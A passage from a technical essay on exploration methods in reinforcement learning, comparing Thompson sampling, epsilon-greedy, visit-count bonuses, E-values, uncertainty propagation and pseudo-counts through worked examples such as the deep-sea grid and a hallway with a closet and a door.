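Osband and colleagues' method also explores deeply, but without relying on optimism. It extends Thompson sampling from single actions to whole episodes. Before each episode, the agent draws one plausible set of action values from its beliefs, then acts greedily on them for the whole episode. Until the agent has opened the chest, about half of these draws imply that it holds treasure. In those episodes, the agent behaves like the optimistic agent, so on average it learns the best policy within $2N$ episodes, or 100 for $N=50$.

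The agent has to keep the same draw for the whole episode. If it drew again at every step, each draw would have an even chance of implying treasure, and the agent would need a favourable draw at every cell on the diagonal. Its chance of opening the chest would be no better than with random actions. Dearden and colleagues' earlier method of sampling action values redrew at each step, so Osband and colleagues don't count it as deep exploration.

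In large problems, an agent can't calculate its beliefs about every action value exactly. Osband and colleagues get approximate draws from those beliefs by fitting the value estimates to randomly perturbed copies of the agent's data. The perturbations largely cancel out when the agent has plenty of data about an action, so the draws are similar. With little data, the draws vary more, and some will be high enough to make the agent try the action.

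The data alone can't provide this variation at first. In a common version of the deep-sea test, every episode gives zero reward until the agent reaches the far corner, so reshuffling past rewards only produces more zeros. For this reason, *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) found that the agent's prior was essential for deep exploration. In effect, the prior has to allow that places the agent hasn't visited might be good.

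The method is much less efficient with neural networks than the ideal calculation suggests. In the same paper, an established method using 20 networks, each paired with a fixed random network as its prior, needed about 5,210 episodes on a grid with $N=20$. That is about 130 times the 40 episodes ($2N$) of the ideal version, but random actions would need about a million episodes, roughly 200 times as many as the established method.

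### Direction without a bonus

These results don't mean that an agent needs counts or explicit beliefs. Earlier researchers had concluded that learning to reach a goal from scratch takes exponentially long, even in a deterministic environment, unless the designer adds something to the learning method. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that penalising the agent for each action or changing its starting estimates is enough to avoid this.

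In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe such an agent. It uses ordinary Q-learning, starts with every estimate at zero and receives −1 for each action until it reaches the goal. It always takes the action with the highest estimate and never explores at random. Trying an action lowers its estimate below zero, so untried actions have higher estimates. In an environment with $n$ states, the agent needs at most on the order of $n^3$ steps to reach the goal.

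No algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do has a better worst-case order. Koenig and Simmons construct an environment where any such algorithm can need $(n^3-n)/6$ steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. But an algorithm can still do much better in other environments. An agent that maps the environment as it explores and takes the shortest known route to the next untried action never does worse than the plain agent when both break ties in the same way. In one environment with 101 states, the plain agent can need 62,475 steps, while the mapping agent needs at most 3,974.

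The plain agent's initial values of zero are optimistic. Every step gives a reward of -1, so zero is higher than any true value, and a greedy agent prefers actions it hasn't tried. The same method would work on the deep-sea grid with a penalty of 1 per step. The penalty would lower every policy's return by $N$, leaving their order unchanged, but would make the initial estimates for untried actions too high. Koenig and Simmons therefore show that an agent can explore efficiently without a separate bonus, but its exploration is still directed.

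Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, using small deterministic grids with a cost for every step. On a representative grid, purely greedy Q-learning found the optimal cost from the starting point in 0.17 seconds on average, compared with 1.28 seconds for entirely random movement. But the greedy agent never learned the correct values for every state, whereas an agent with $\varepsilon=0.9$ did in every run. In an open grid with a distant goal, an agent moving at random also found the goal sooner than a greedy one.

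*NFQ2.0* (2025), which trains a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, also found that setting ε to zero did no harm when the designers had shaped the reward to guide learning. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tests more broadly whether exploration can emerge in an agent trained only to maximise reward. Its experiments vary how often the agent meets the same environment, how much it remembers and how far ahead it values reward. That possibility fits the Bayes-optimal ideal, in which an agent that can remember and reuse what it learns has a reason to explore without a bonus.

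### Longer random moves

Random exploration can repeat an action for several steps instead of choosing a new one each time. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, argue that the main weakness of ε-greedy is its lack of persistence, because an agent that keeps changing direction rarely gets far from its usual path. In their version, εz-greedy, the agent explores by picking a random action and repeating it for a random number of steps. The probability of repeating it for $n$ steps is proportional to $1/n^2$, so most runs are short, but very long ones still occur occasionally. Some ecologists use similar distributions to model how animals search for food.

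This makes a huge difference on the deep-sea grid if "right" is the same action in every cell. With $N=50$, about 1.2% of random runs last at least 50 steps, and half of those go right. An agent that explores all the time has at least a 0.6% chance of opening the chest in each episode, so it needs about 160 episodes at most. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the run has to begin on the first step, which raises the figure to about 1,600. Both are far below $2^{50}$, even though the agent keeps no record of what it has tried.

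In Osband and colleagues' original version, however, the action that moves the agent right varies randomly from cell to cell. Repeating an action is then no better than choosing at random each time, so an agent that explores all the time again needs $2^{50}$ episodes. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do badly in this case, in mazes that turn every few steps, and in grids full of obstacles that end the episode. Their agent's advantage comes from the designer's assumption that actions have similar effects in different places.

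They also point out a benefit of exploration that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. If an agent's estimates guide its exploration, a bad estimate can lead it to collect uninformative data, which can make later estimates worse. ε-greedy breaks this cycle because the agent always has some chance of trying any sequence of actions. εz-greedy improved results on the Atari games where exploration was hardest, with little loss on the others.

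### When ε-greedy is enough

The deep-sea example was designed to be hard for random exploration. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, ask which features of a problem make ε-greedy efficient. They conclude that it is efficient when the agent can improve in steps, each time finding a better policy near its current one, instead of having to stumble on the best policy by chance.

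They measure how easy this is with the *myopic exploration gap*. If the agent's current greedy policy is $\pi$, the gap is

$$\alpha=\max_{\pi',\,c}\;\frac{V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi}}{\sqrt c}$$

where $V$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi'$ is any alternative policy, and $c\ge 1$ must be large enough that neither policy takes any action in any state more than $c$ times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is large if some alternative is much better and the agent often strays onto its path. The number of episodes in which the agent follows a poor policy is at most on the order of $1/\alpha^2$, multiplied by factors for the length of the episode and the complexity of the problem.

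For example, suppose an agent has to cross a grid in exactly 13 steps to reach a goal worth 1, with four actions to choose from at each step. If the goal is the only reward, $1/\alpha^2$ can be as high as $4(4/\varepsilon)^{13}$, which is 40 trillion when $\varepsilon=0.4$. If there is also a small reward every three steps along the route, the agent has to get at most three random steps right to find the next one, and $1/\alpha^2$ falls to at most 676,000.

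Breadcrumbs can also make things worse. In another version of the grid, they lead to a corner away from the goal. The agent learns to follow them, gets stuck in the corner and then needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal.

ε-greedy can also be efficient if the choice of action hardly affects which state comes next, because every policy then visits much the same states. In the extreme case, the agent faces a series of separate bandit problems. Its regret over $T$ episodes grows as $T^{2/3}$, which is manageable but still faster than the $\sqrt T$ that the best directed methods achieve. At a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

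In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) describe Dann and colleagues' bounds as impractical and often too loose to be informative. They mapped every state in 155 deterministic environments based on Atari games, other video games and grid worlds, and calculated the average reward an agent would get by taking each action and then acting at random. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest average is optimal.

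This suggests a simple algorithm. From the starting state, the agent tries each action many times, acting randomly for the rest of each episode, and keeps the action with the best average result. It then does the same for the second step, and so on. If one step of lookahead isn't enough, it can compare all sequences of $k$ actions instead.

With $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $m$ random episodes for each sequence, the algorithm needs

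$$H^2A^k m=H^2A^{h},\qquad h=k+\log_A m$$

steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues call the smallest workable value of $h$ the *effective horizon*. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions in their version, it is at most 10.2. The formula then gives about 180 million steps, compared with a worst case of about $10^{25}$ for an environment of that size. Two standard deep learning algorithms that explore at random, PPO and DQN, learned the optimal policy in under 1.5 million.

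PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where acting greedily on the random averages was optimal, but in only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon was also a much better predictor of how long PPO and DQN would take than a bound based on optimistic exploration. These experiments show that random exploration is often sufficient, but they provide little evidence about whether directed exploration would have been slower, because neither algorithm uses optimism.

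The effective horizon also doesn't justify random exploration when only one sequence of actions leads to a reward, as on the deep-sea grid, because it is then about as long as the whole episode. The original results cover only deterministic environments, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extended the approach to stochastic ones.

### More actions than the agent has time to try

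Directed exploration can be too broad, as UCB1 was with 200 bad actions. *Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) argues that this is why large systems often use ε-greedy despite its faults. Optimism and Thompson sampling search widely until the agent has resolved its uncertainty, which helps only if enough time remains to use what it has learned. ε-greedy limits how often the agent departs from its usual policy. Osband's method keeps that limit but chooses more carefully what to try.

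Most of the time, the agent follows a nearly greedy policy. On the remaining steps, it considers an alternative only if

$$\text{expected improvement}\times\text{surprisal}\;\ge\;\lambda$$

For any action other than the one the agent currently rates best, the expected improvement equals the value of perfect information. Surprisal measures how unlikely the usual policy is to take the action, up to a cap of 10, and $\lambda$ is a fixed threshold, which Osband sets at 0.1. If the usual policy is purely greedy, every other action has the maximum surprisal, so the agent tries only those with an expected improvement of at least 0.1/10 = 0.01. In the earlier three-action bandit, it would try the 0.8 action, whose expected improvement is 0.040, but not the 0.3 action, whose expected improvement is 0.000076.

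The rule can also exclude actions the agent has never tried. Suppose each action gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely. If the highest estimated success rate so far is $v$, the expected improvement from an untried action is $(1-v)^2/2$. This falls below 0.01 once $v$ exceeds about 0.86, and the agent then stops trying new actions, however many are left. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 steps, UCB1 would instead try every action once.

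Osband tested the method over 1,000 steps. With ten actions, it did about as well as Thompson sampling. As the number of actions grew to 1,000, the method's regret stayed nearly flat, while regret increased for Thompson sampling and for ε-greedy with a shrinking ε. An adapted version with the same settings also matched or beat a form of Thompson sampling on deep-sea grids.

The rule weighs exploration the same way however many steps remain, which is a weakness in longer runs. An agent that has found an action worth 0.87 won't look for a better one even if it has a million steps left and hundreds of untried actions, some of which probably give more than 0.99. Osband presents the rule as a heuristic for limited budgets and leaves a full bound on its regret in noisy bandits as an open problem.

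### Which direction?

The deep-sea example shows that directing exploration can help enormously. Sasikumar needs a stronger conclusion to recommend visit counts in particular. The methods that outperform random exploration in that example use optimism about values or random draws from an agent's beliefs. Osband and colleagues criticize common count bonuses, partly because these treat the uncertainty in each state separately.

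Counts would still do well on the deep-sea grid. With $N=50$, the boat can reach 1,275 cells, each with two actions. An agent that doesn't know where the chest is but heads for an untried action in every episode will try all 2,550 within 2,550 episodes. That is far fewer than the 1.1 quadrillion episodes that random actions would need, but it can be about 50 times as many as the optimist needs. The optimist is faster because it knows where the chest is and ignores cells that don't lead there.

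In the bandit with 200 bad actions, by contrast, an agent with a count bonus made more than six times as many bad choices as an ε-greedy agent. Whether a count bonus works better than random exploration therefore depends on how far away the useful information is, how many irrelevant things the agent could try first and how much time it has.

Counts aren't necessarily the best guide even when an agent has no other information about where the goal is. In *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig shows that always taking the shortest known path to the nearest unvisited state doesn't minimise the worst-case time to reach the goal, even among methods that start with no knowledge of the environment.

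## What does a count miss about where an action leads?

A low visit count can send an agent to places where it has little to gain. A high count can also mislead the agent. Because the count covers only the action itself, it can discourage the agent from repeating an action even when the agent knows very little about where that action leads.

Suppose every episode starts in a hallway with a closet and a door. The closet is a dead end, so opening it ends the episode. The door leads to a landing with 100 rooms, and the episode ends when the agent enters one of them. So far, the agent has opened the closet four times and gone through the door 100 times, entering each room once. With an exploration bonus of $1/\sqrt N$, the numbers are:

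| Action | Visit count | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Open the closet | 4 | 0.5 |
| Go through the door | 100 | 0.1 |
| Enter any one of the rooms | 1 | 1 |

In the hallway, the closet's bonus is five times the door's, although the agent knows the closet better than any of the rooms. Starting from scratch, an agent that always took the least-tried action in its current state would open the closet in 500 of 1,000 episodes and enter each room only five times. If it spread its visits evenly, it would see the closet and each room about ten times.

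### Treating uncertainty as a reward

Meuleau and Bourgine (1999) proposed a remedy in *Exploration of Multi-State Environments*. They first measure the uncertainty about each action locally, as if each state were a separate bandit. They then treat this uncertainty as a reward and let the usual value equations carry it back to earlier actions. If we leave out the real rewards and write $b(s,a)$ for the local uncertainty, the total for each action is

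$$U(s,a)=b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}U(s',a')$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and the bonuses above, each room's total is 1 and the closet's is 0.5. The door's total is $0.1+0.9\times1=1.0$, so it now ranks well above the closet.

MBIE-EB carries its bonuses back in the same way, so it avoids the hallway mistake, which affects agents that compare only the counts of the actions currently available. But carrying uncertainty back doesn't help the agent judge whether the rooms are worth entering, because a hundred barren rooms raise the door's total as much as a hundred promising ones.

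To solve this equation, an agent needs a model of where its actions lead, and it has to solve it again as the counts change. Many agents, including those that use ordinary Q-learning, are *model-free*, meaning they learn action values without such a model. Such an agent can add a bonus to each reward it receives, but the bonus for an action shrinks each time the agent takes it, while the usual methods for learning values assume that the reward for an action doesn't depend on how often the agent has taken it.

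### Counts that include what comes next

Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA the Explorer*, get around this problem with a second set of estimates, called *E-values*. The agent learns them alongside its ordinary action values, but as if every reward were zero. The true E-value of every action is therefore zero. The agent starts each one at 1, so any amount still above zero reflects a lack of experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, reaching $s'$ and choosing $a'$ there, it makes the update

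$$E(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,E(s,a)+\alpha\,\gamma_E\,E(s',a')$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma_E$, which is less than 1, controls how much the next step matters. If an action ends the episode, the last term is zero and each visit multiplies the E-value by $1-\alpha$. After $n$ visits it is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so a logarithm recovers the visit count:

$$\log_{1-\alpha}E(s,a)=n$$

For other actions, the same logarithm gives a *generalised count*, which rises more slowly when an action leads to unfamiliar places. Here are the first three updates for the closet and the door, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma_E=0.9$, if the agent enters a new room each time:

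| Visits | Closet: E-value | Closet: generalised count | Door: E-value | Door: generalised count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | $0.9\times1+0.09\times1=0.99$ | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2 | $0.9\times0.99+0.09\times1=0.981$ | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 3 | $0.9\times0.981+0.09\times1=0.9729$ | 0.26 |

After 100 trips into 100 different rooms, the door's E-value is about 0.9 and its generalised count is about 1. Each further round through all the rooms adds about 1 to that count. Choshen and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated trees of this shape. In the hallway, the door now has a count of 1 and the closet a count of 4, which is the right order.

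The update uses the action the agent takes next, even if another action there has a higher E-value. This ensures that a route becomes less attractive as the agent repeats it. If the agent goes around a loop, the highest E-value on the loop must fall, because the update averages it with the next action's discounted E-value, which was no higher even before discounting. But the generalised count then depends on which actions the agent tends to take next. If the agent had entered the same room on 50 trips in a row, the door's generalised count would be about 33, even though the agent had never seen the other 99 rooms.

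An agent can use generalised counts wherever it would use ordinary ones. Choshen and colleagues also use them to replace random choice. If a rule such as Boltzmann choice would take action $a$ with probability $f(a)$, their agent takes the action with the largest ratio of $f(a)$ to its count. With ordinary counts, the agent takes each action as often as the random rule would in the long run, while with generalised counts it gives extra tries to actions that lead to unfamiliar places. If the rule gave the closet and the door equal probability, the agent in the example would choose the closet using ordinary counts and the door using generalised ones.

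They tested this on a "bridge" the agent has to cross, and measured how far its value estimates along the best route were from the true values. On a bridge of length 15, the agents with generalised counts reached a low error first. An ε-greedy agent, its count-based equivalent and a UCB rule with ordinary counts all failed to converge.

On a bridge of length 5, they compared both kinds of count with the error remaining in each estimate. Actions with the same visit count could have very different errors, whereas actions with the same generalised count had almost the same error. This is direct evidence that ordinary counts miss something, but it comes from one small environment and an agent that used generalised counts to choose its actions.

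Choshen and colleagues also tried MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and is rewarded only at the goal. A Boltzmann agent failed to solve it within 1,000 episodes. An agent with $\gamma_E=0.99$ soon reached the goal in most episodes. It also did better than an agent with $\gamma_E=0$, whose E-values are equivalent to ordinary counts, and this improvement came from taking later steps into account.

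Their result on the Atari game Freeway is harder to interpret. They added a bonus based on E-values to DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. With the bonus, DQN converged after about 2 million steps, compared with 10 million for an earlier method that estimated counts from a model of past screens. But they didn't run the game with $\gamma_E=0$, so the speedup may have come from a better way of estimating counts rather than from looking ahead.

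### Adding up uncertainty along a path

Osband and Van Roy (2016) argue in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent that adds a separate bonus at every step can become far too optimistic about the whole path. Each bonus may be reasonable for its own step, but adding them together treats every reward as underestimated, when the agent will have underestimated some and overestimated others.

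O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, give an example with two actions. One brings a single reward with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and ends the episode. The other starts a chain of $H$ steps, each with a reward whose noise has variance $\sigma^2/H$. The total reward is equally noisy in both cases, so after $n$ tries of each action the agent should be equally uncertain about them, with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. But if it adds up a bonus for each step of the chain, it gets

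$$H\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}}=\sqrt H\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

For a chain of ten steps, the bonus is 3.2 times too large. The agent has to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses are equal.

Variances of independent errors do add up correctly, so O'Donoghue and colleagues carry those back instead. Their *uncertainty Bellman equation* is

$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,u(s',a')$$

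where $\nu(s,a)$ is the local uncertainty, which in simple cases is a constant divided by the visit count. On the chain, this gives $H\times\sigma^2/(Hn)=\sigma^2/n$, as it should. In the hallway, with $\nu=1/N$, the closet's variance is 0.25 and the door's is $0.01+1=1.01$, so the door still comes out ahead.

They prove that $u$ is at least as large as the true variance of the agent's beliefs about an action's value if rewards have known limits and the agent can't return to a state within an episode. The agent draws a random value for each action from a normal distribution with variance $u$, then takes the action with the highest value.

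In one test, agents chose between a ten-step chain with an average total reward of 0 and a single reward averaging 1. Over 500 runs, the agent using the new equation quickly settled on the better action, while an agent with added bonuses took much longer. But the first agent chose by random draws and the second by optimism, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the variances.

The equation corrects the excess along a path, but not the excess across possible outcomes. Suppose the door sends the agent to one of the 100 rooms at random, and all the rooms' rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 trips, the agent has seen each room about ten times. Its error for each room is typically $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, but its error for the door is only about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.032, because the rooms' errors mostly cancel in the average. If the agent averages the rooms' bonuses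 or their variances, it still gets 0.32. (When the agent can choose its room, the cancellation matters less, because it can pick whichever room turns out best.)

Osband and Van Roy generalize the same tenfold excess to a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$. Their alternative is *posterior sampling*, a form of Thompson sampling that draws a whole environment before each episode. A single draw is too high for some states and too low for others, so its errors cancel much as real ones do.

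Posterior sampling learned the best policy in every run on chains of up to 100 states, where only going right at every step brings a positive expected reward. It was many orders of magnitude more efficient than UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm, even on fairly small chains.

Osband and Van Roy suspected that an optimistic algorithm that fully accounted for cancelling errors would be too hard to compute. Later work has made count bonuses look better than this comparison suggests. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the count-bonus algorithm UCBVI has a worst-case regret on the order of $H\sqrt{|S||A|T}$ over $T$ steps, ignoring logarithms and given enough episodes. Osband and Van Roy proved the same order for posterior sampling, but only on average over environments drawn from the agent's prior.

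On Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced DQN's ε-greedy choices with draws based on their equation, which raised its score in 51 of 57 games. They also tested a DQN agent that received the square root of the local uncertainty as an extra reward:

| Method | Median score, as % of human score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with ε-greedy | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with a reward bonus | 77 | 24 |
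| Uncertainty equation, one step at a time | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty equation, 150 steps at a time | 126 | 35 |

The last two rows differ only in how quickly the agent carries uncertainty back to earlier steps, so the improvement between them suggests that distant uncertainty matters in these games. The rows don't isolate the benefit of using variances, because the agent with the reward bonus still explored by ε-greedy. The proof doesn't apply to these games, because an Atari agent can return to earlier states and its policy keeps changing.

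### Bonuses on rewards or on values

An agent can add its bonus to the reward it receives or directly to the value estimates it uses to choose actions. This choice matters because a reward bonus arrives only after the agent has taken the action, which can be too late.

A model-free agent on the landing has never entered any of the 100 rooms. All its estimates start at zero, its learning rate is 0.1 and there are no real rewards. It enters one room, receives a bonus of 1 and raises its estimate for that room to 0.1. The other 99 estimates are still zero, so the bonus leads a greedy agent back to the room it has already visited. Later bonuses are smaller but always positive, so the estimate never returns to zero and the agent never enters another room. To try the others, it also needs some random exploration, and O'Donoghue and colleagues found that their agent with a reward bonus did need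 ε-greedy to perform well.

If the agent instead adds a bonus to its estimates when choosing an action, or starts with high estimates, the untried rooms look best from the beginning. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this *first-visit optimism* and proposes a value bonus that doesn't have to be built up from reward bonuses.

*An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Yasui, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, compared both approaches. Yasui designed six small environments, each hard to explore for a different reason, and tested twelve exploration methods in them. After each agent had explored during a training phase, Yasui measured how much reward its learned policy earned over 100,000 steps, with 72 runs for each method's best settings.

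Methods that used inflated value estimates usually beat methods that added a bonus to the reward. In one environment, the agent finds small rewards near the start that shrink as it moves toward a large reward at the far end. High starting estimates and an upper-confidence method called L-UCLS solved it consistently, while ordinary count bonuses sometimes left the agent stuck near the start. In another environment, the agent must cross a mountain for many steps before skiing down to a large reward. The same two methods consistently found the best policy, while agents with reward bonuses sometimes skied down at once for a small reward.

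Yasui also tested IEQL+, Meuleau and Bourgine's method for Q-learning, which combines a reward bonus with high starting estimates. It did about as well as a plain count bonus in most of the environments. Yasui suspects that the reward bonuses distracted the agent from the exploration its high starting estimates would have encouraged.

The evidence for inflated values is limited mainly to two variants of L-UCLS and high starting estimates, and the high estimates failed in the largest environment. ε-greedy did well there, and it was among the best methods in a version of MountainCar with a single reward at the goal. None of the twelve methods consistently found a near-optimal policy when the rewards were very noisy. Most settings of most methods also failed to learn a near-optimal policy in any environment, so finding good settings might take more effort than good exploration saves.

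### Novel places within reach

An agent can also avoid the hallway mistake by choosing a destination instead of a next action. If it decides to visit a rarely seen room, it will go through the door however often it has done so before. But the least-visited place may be one it can't reach. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two unconnected rooms. The agent starts most episodes in one of them, so the other has lower counts. If it picks its destination by novelty alone, it chooses a spot in the other room and gets stuck at the wall.

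Their method, SUN (short for "successor-to-novelty"), scores each possible goal $g$ by

$$\text{SUN}(g\mid s)=\frac{V(s,g)}{N(g)},\qquad V(s,g)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $s$ to $g$. If it can't get there at all, $V$ is zero and so is the score, however novel the goal. In the hallway, with $\gamma=0.95$, the closet is one step away and scores $0.95/4=0.24$. Each room is two steps away and scores $0.95^2/1=0.90$, so the agent heads for a room.

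The discount factor sets the trade-off between novelty and distance. With $\gamma=0.95$, a goal ten steps away with four visits scores 0.15 and a goal 60 steps away with one visit scores 0.05, so the agent chooses the nearer goal. With $\gamma=0.99$, the scores are 0.23 and 0.55, so the agent chooses the distant goal.

The agent has to learn $V$ from experience, so it may pick an unreachable goal by mistake. It therefore keeps checking its estimate on the way. If $V$ falls below its value when the agent chose the goal, the agent has probably misjudged the goal or strayed from its route, and it picks another goal.

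Yang and colleagues tested SUN without task reward in grid worlds, standard control problems and simulated robot tasks, with 20 runs of each method. They compared it with random exploration and with AdaGoal and DISCOVER, two methods that choose goals partly or wholly by how much several value estimates disagree. They scored each method by the share of the environment it had visited, averaged over training. SUN scored 0.860, AdaGoal 0.787, DISCOVER 0.742 and random exploration 0.402. In the two grid worlds with unreachable areas, SUN chose unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as a version that used novelty alone.

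Most of SUN's advantage comes from the score itself. A version that kept one goal for a whole episode still reached 0.825, and one that added novelty and reachability instead of multiplying them reached 0.841. Novelty alone was enough in MountainCar, where the agent can reach every goal.

These tests measured how much of the environment the agent covered, not how much reward it found, so they don't show whether the extra coverage was worth the effort. SUN also chooses goals only from places the agent has already been, and it doesn't rate a goal higher for new places along the way. An agent that had entered one of the 100 rooms could choose that room or the landing as its goal, but not any of the other 99 rooms.

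## What happens when almost every state is new?

A visit count is useful only if the agent returns to the same states, but in a large environment it may never see exactly the same state twice. In the Atari video games that researchers often use to test exploration, each frame has 160 by 210 pixels, and each pixel can have 128 values, so there are about $10^{70{,}800}$ possible frames. A game can produce only a tiny fraction of them, but one car in a different position is enough to make a frame new.

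Even at the end of training, the agent's count is zero for nearly every state. Sasikumar points out that nearly every state gets the same bonus, so the agent has no reason to prefer one unvisited state to another. It might cross a busy road 1,000 times and still treat the next crossing as completely new because the traffic has changed. MBIE-EB's guarantee doesn't help, because with this many states it would allow more poor steps than any training run could contain.

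The agent needs a count that can be above zero for a state it has never visited, provided it has visited many similar ones. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, call such a number a *pseudo-count* and derive it from a model of the agent's past experience.

### From a density model to a count

A *density model* gives each state a probability, which depends on the states the agent has seen so far. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability of state $x$ now, and let $\rho'(x)$ be its probability after the model has seen $x$ once more. If the model simply kept a table, with $N$ visits to $x$ among $n$ observations, these probabilities would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Bellemare and colleagues require the same relation from any density model, but with two unknowns, the pseudo-count $\hat N(x)$ and a total $\hat n$:

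$$\rho(x)=\frac{\hat N(x)}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'(x)=\frac{\hat N(x)+1}{\hat n+1}$$

The first equation gives $\hat n=\hat N/\rho$. Putting this into the second gives $\rho'(\hat N/\rho+1)=\hat N+1$, and solving for $\hat N$ gives

$$\hat N(x)=\frac{\rho(x)\,(1-\rho'(x))}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}$$

Suppose the model gives an unvisited state a probability of 0.010 and would raise it to 0.012 after one visit. The pseudo-count is $0.010\times0.988/0.002$, or 4.9, so the state is treated as if the agent had visited it about five times. If one visit would raise the probability to 0.2 instead, the pseudo-count would be only 0.04. A state therefore has a high pseudo-count if another visit would barely change the model.

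The formula makes sense only if a visit to $x$ raises the model's probability for $x$. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model must learn more slowly over time. Suppose a model instead always moves 1% of the way toward its latest observation. A state's pseudo-count is then 99 times its probability. If a state makes up a tenth of the agent's experience, its pseudo-count would stay at about 9.9 after a thousand visits or a million, so its bonus would never fade.

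Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The chicken waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked up for the next 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the true count, even though the cars were in different positions each time. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures and had a different ratio. The pseudo-count for the top also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting at the bottom, because the two scenes look partly alike.

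To turn the pseudo-count into a bonus, Bellemare and colleagues add

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N(x)+0.01}}$$

to the reward. A completely new state earns 0.5, and a state with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005. They compared this form of bonus with one that shrinks as $1/\hat N$ and with one based on how much a visit raises the logarithm of the state's probability. Across 60 Atari games, all three did about equally well after 50 million frames, but the square-root bonus was ahead after 200 million. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that the $1/\hat N$ bonus drops too abruptly. This fits Kolter and Ng's theorem about bonuses that shrink too fast, although the theorem doesn't cover agents of this kind.

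### Counting familiar features

Martin and colleagues use a simpler density model, which describes each state by a list of features that are either present (1) or absent (0). If a feature has had a certain value in $N$ of the $t$ states seen so far, the model gives that value a probability of $(N+\tfrac12)/(t+1)$. It multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole state.

In their example, there are three features and the agent has seen the state (0,1,0) three times. It has never seen (1,1,0) or (1,0,1). The first of these differs from the familiar state in one feature, so its density is $\tfrac18\times\tfrac78\times\tfrac78$, or about 0.1. The second differs in all three, so its density is $(\tfrac18)^3$, or about 0.002. We can carry the example through to the bonus:

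| State | True visits | Density now | Density after one more visit | Pseudo-count | Bonus $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 3 | 0.670 | 0.729 | 3.07 | 0.57 |
| (1,1,0) | 0 | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 | 1.43 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 3.63 |

An ordinary count would be zero for both unvisited states. The pseudo-count gives the less familiar one a bonus 2.5 times as large as the other's. The pseudo-count is also close to the true count of 3 for the state the agent has visited.

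But because the model treats the features as independent, a new combination of familiar features can look familiar. Suppose one feature records whether the agent is holding a key and another whether it is at a locked door. In 100 observations, the agent has held the key away from the door 50 times and stood at the door without the key 50 times. It has never stood at the door with the key, but the formula gives that state a pseudo-count of about 38. If the key opens the door, this may be the state most worth trying. A designer could add a feature for the combination, but would have to know that the combination matters.

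### Hash codes, successors and random networks

Tang and colleagues sort states into groups instead of modelling their density. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, says their agent converts each state into a *hash code* and counts how often each code occurs. Similar states tend to get the same code. The length of the code limits how fine the groups can be. Ten binary digits give 1,024 codes, so 100 million frames would average nearly 98,000 per group. With 64 digits, there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ codes, and most counts could be zero again.

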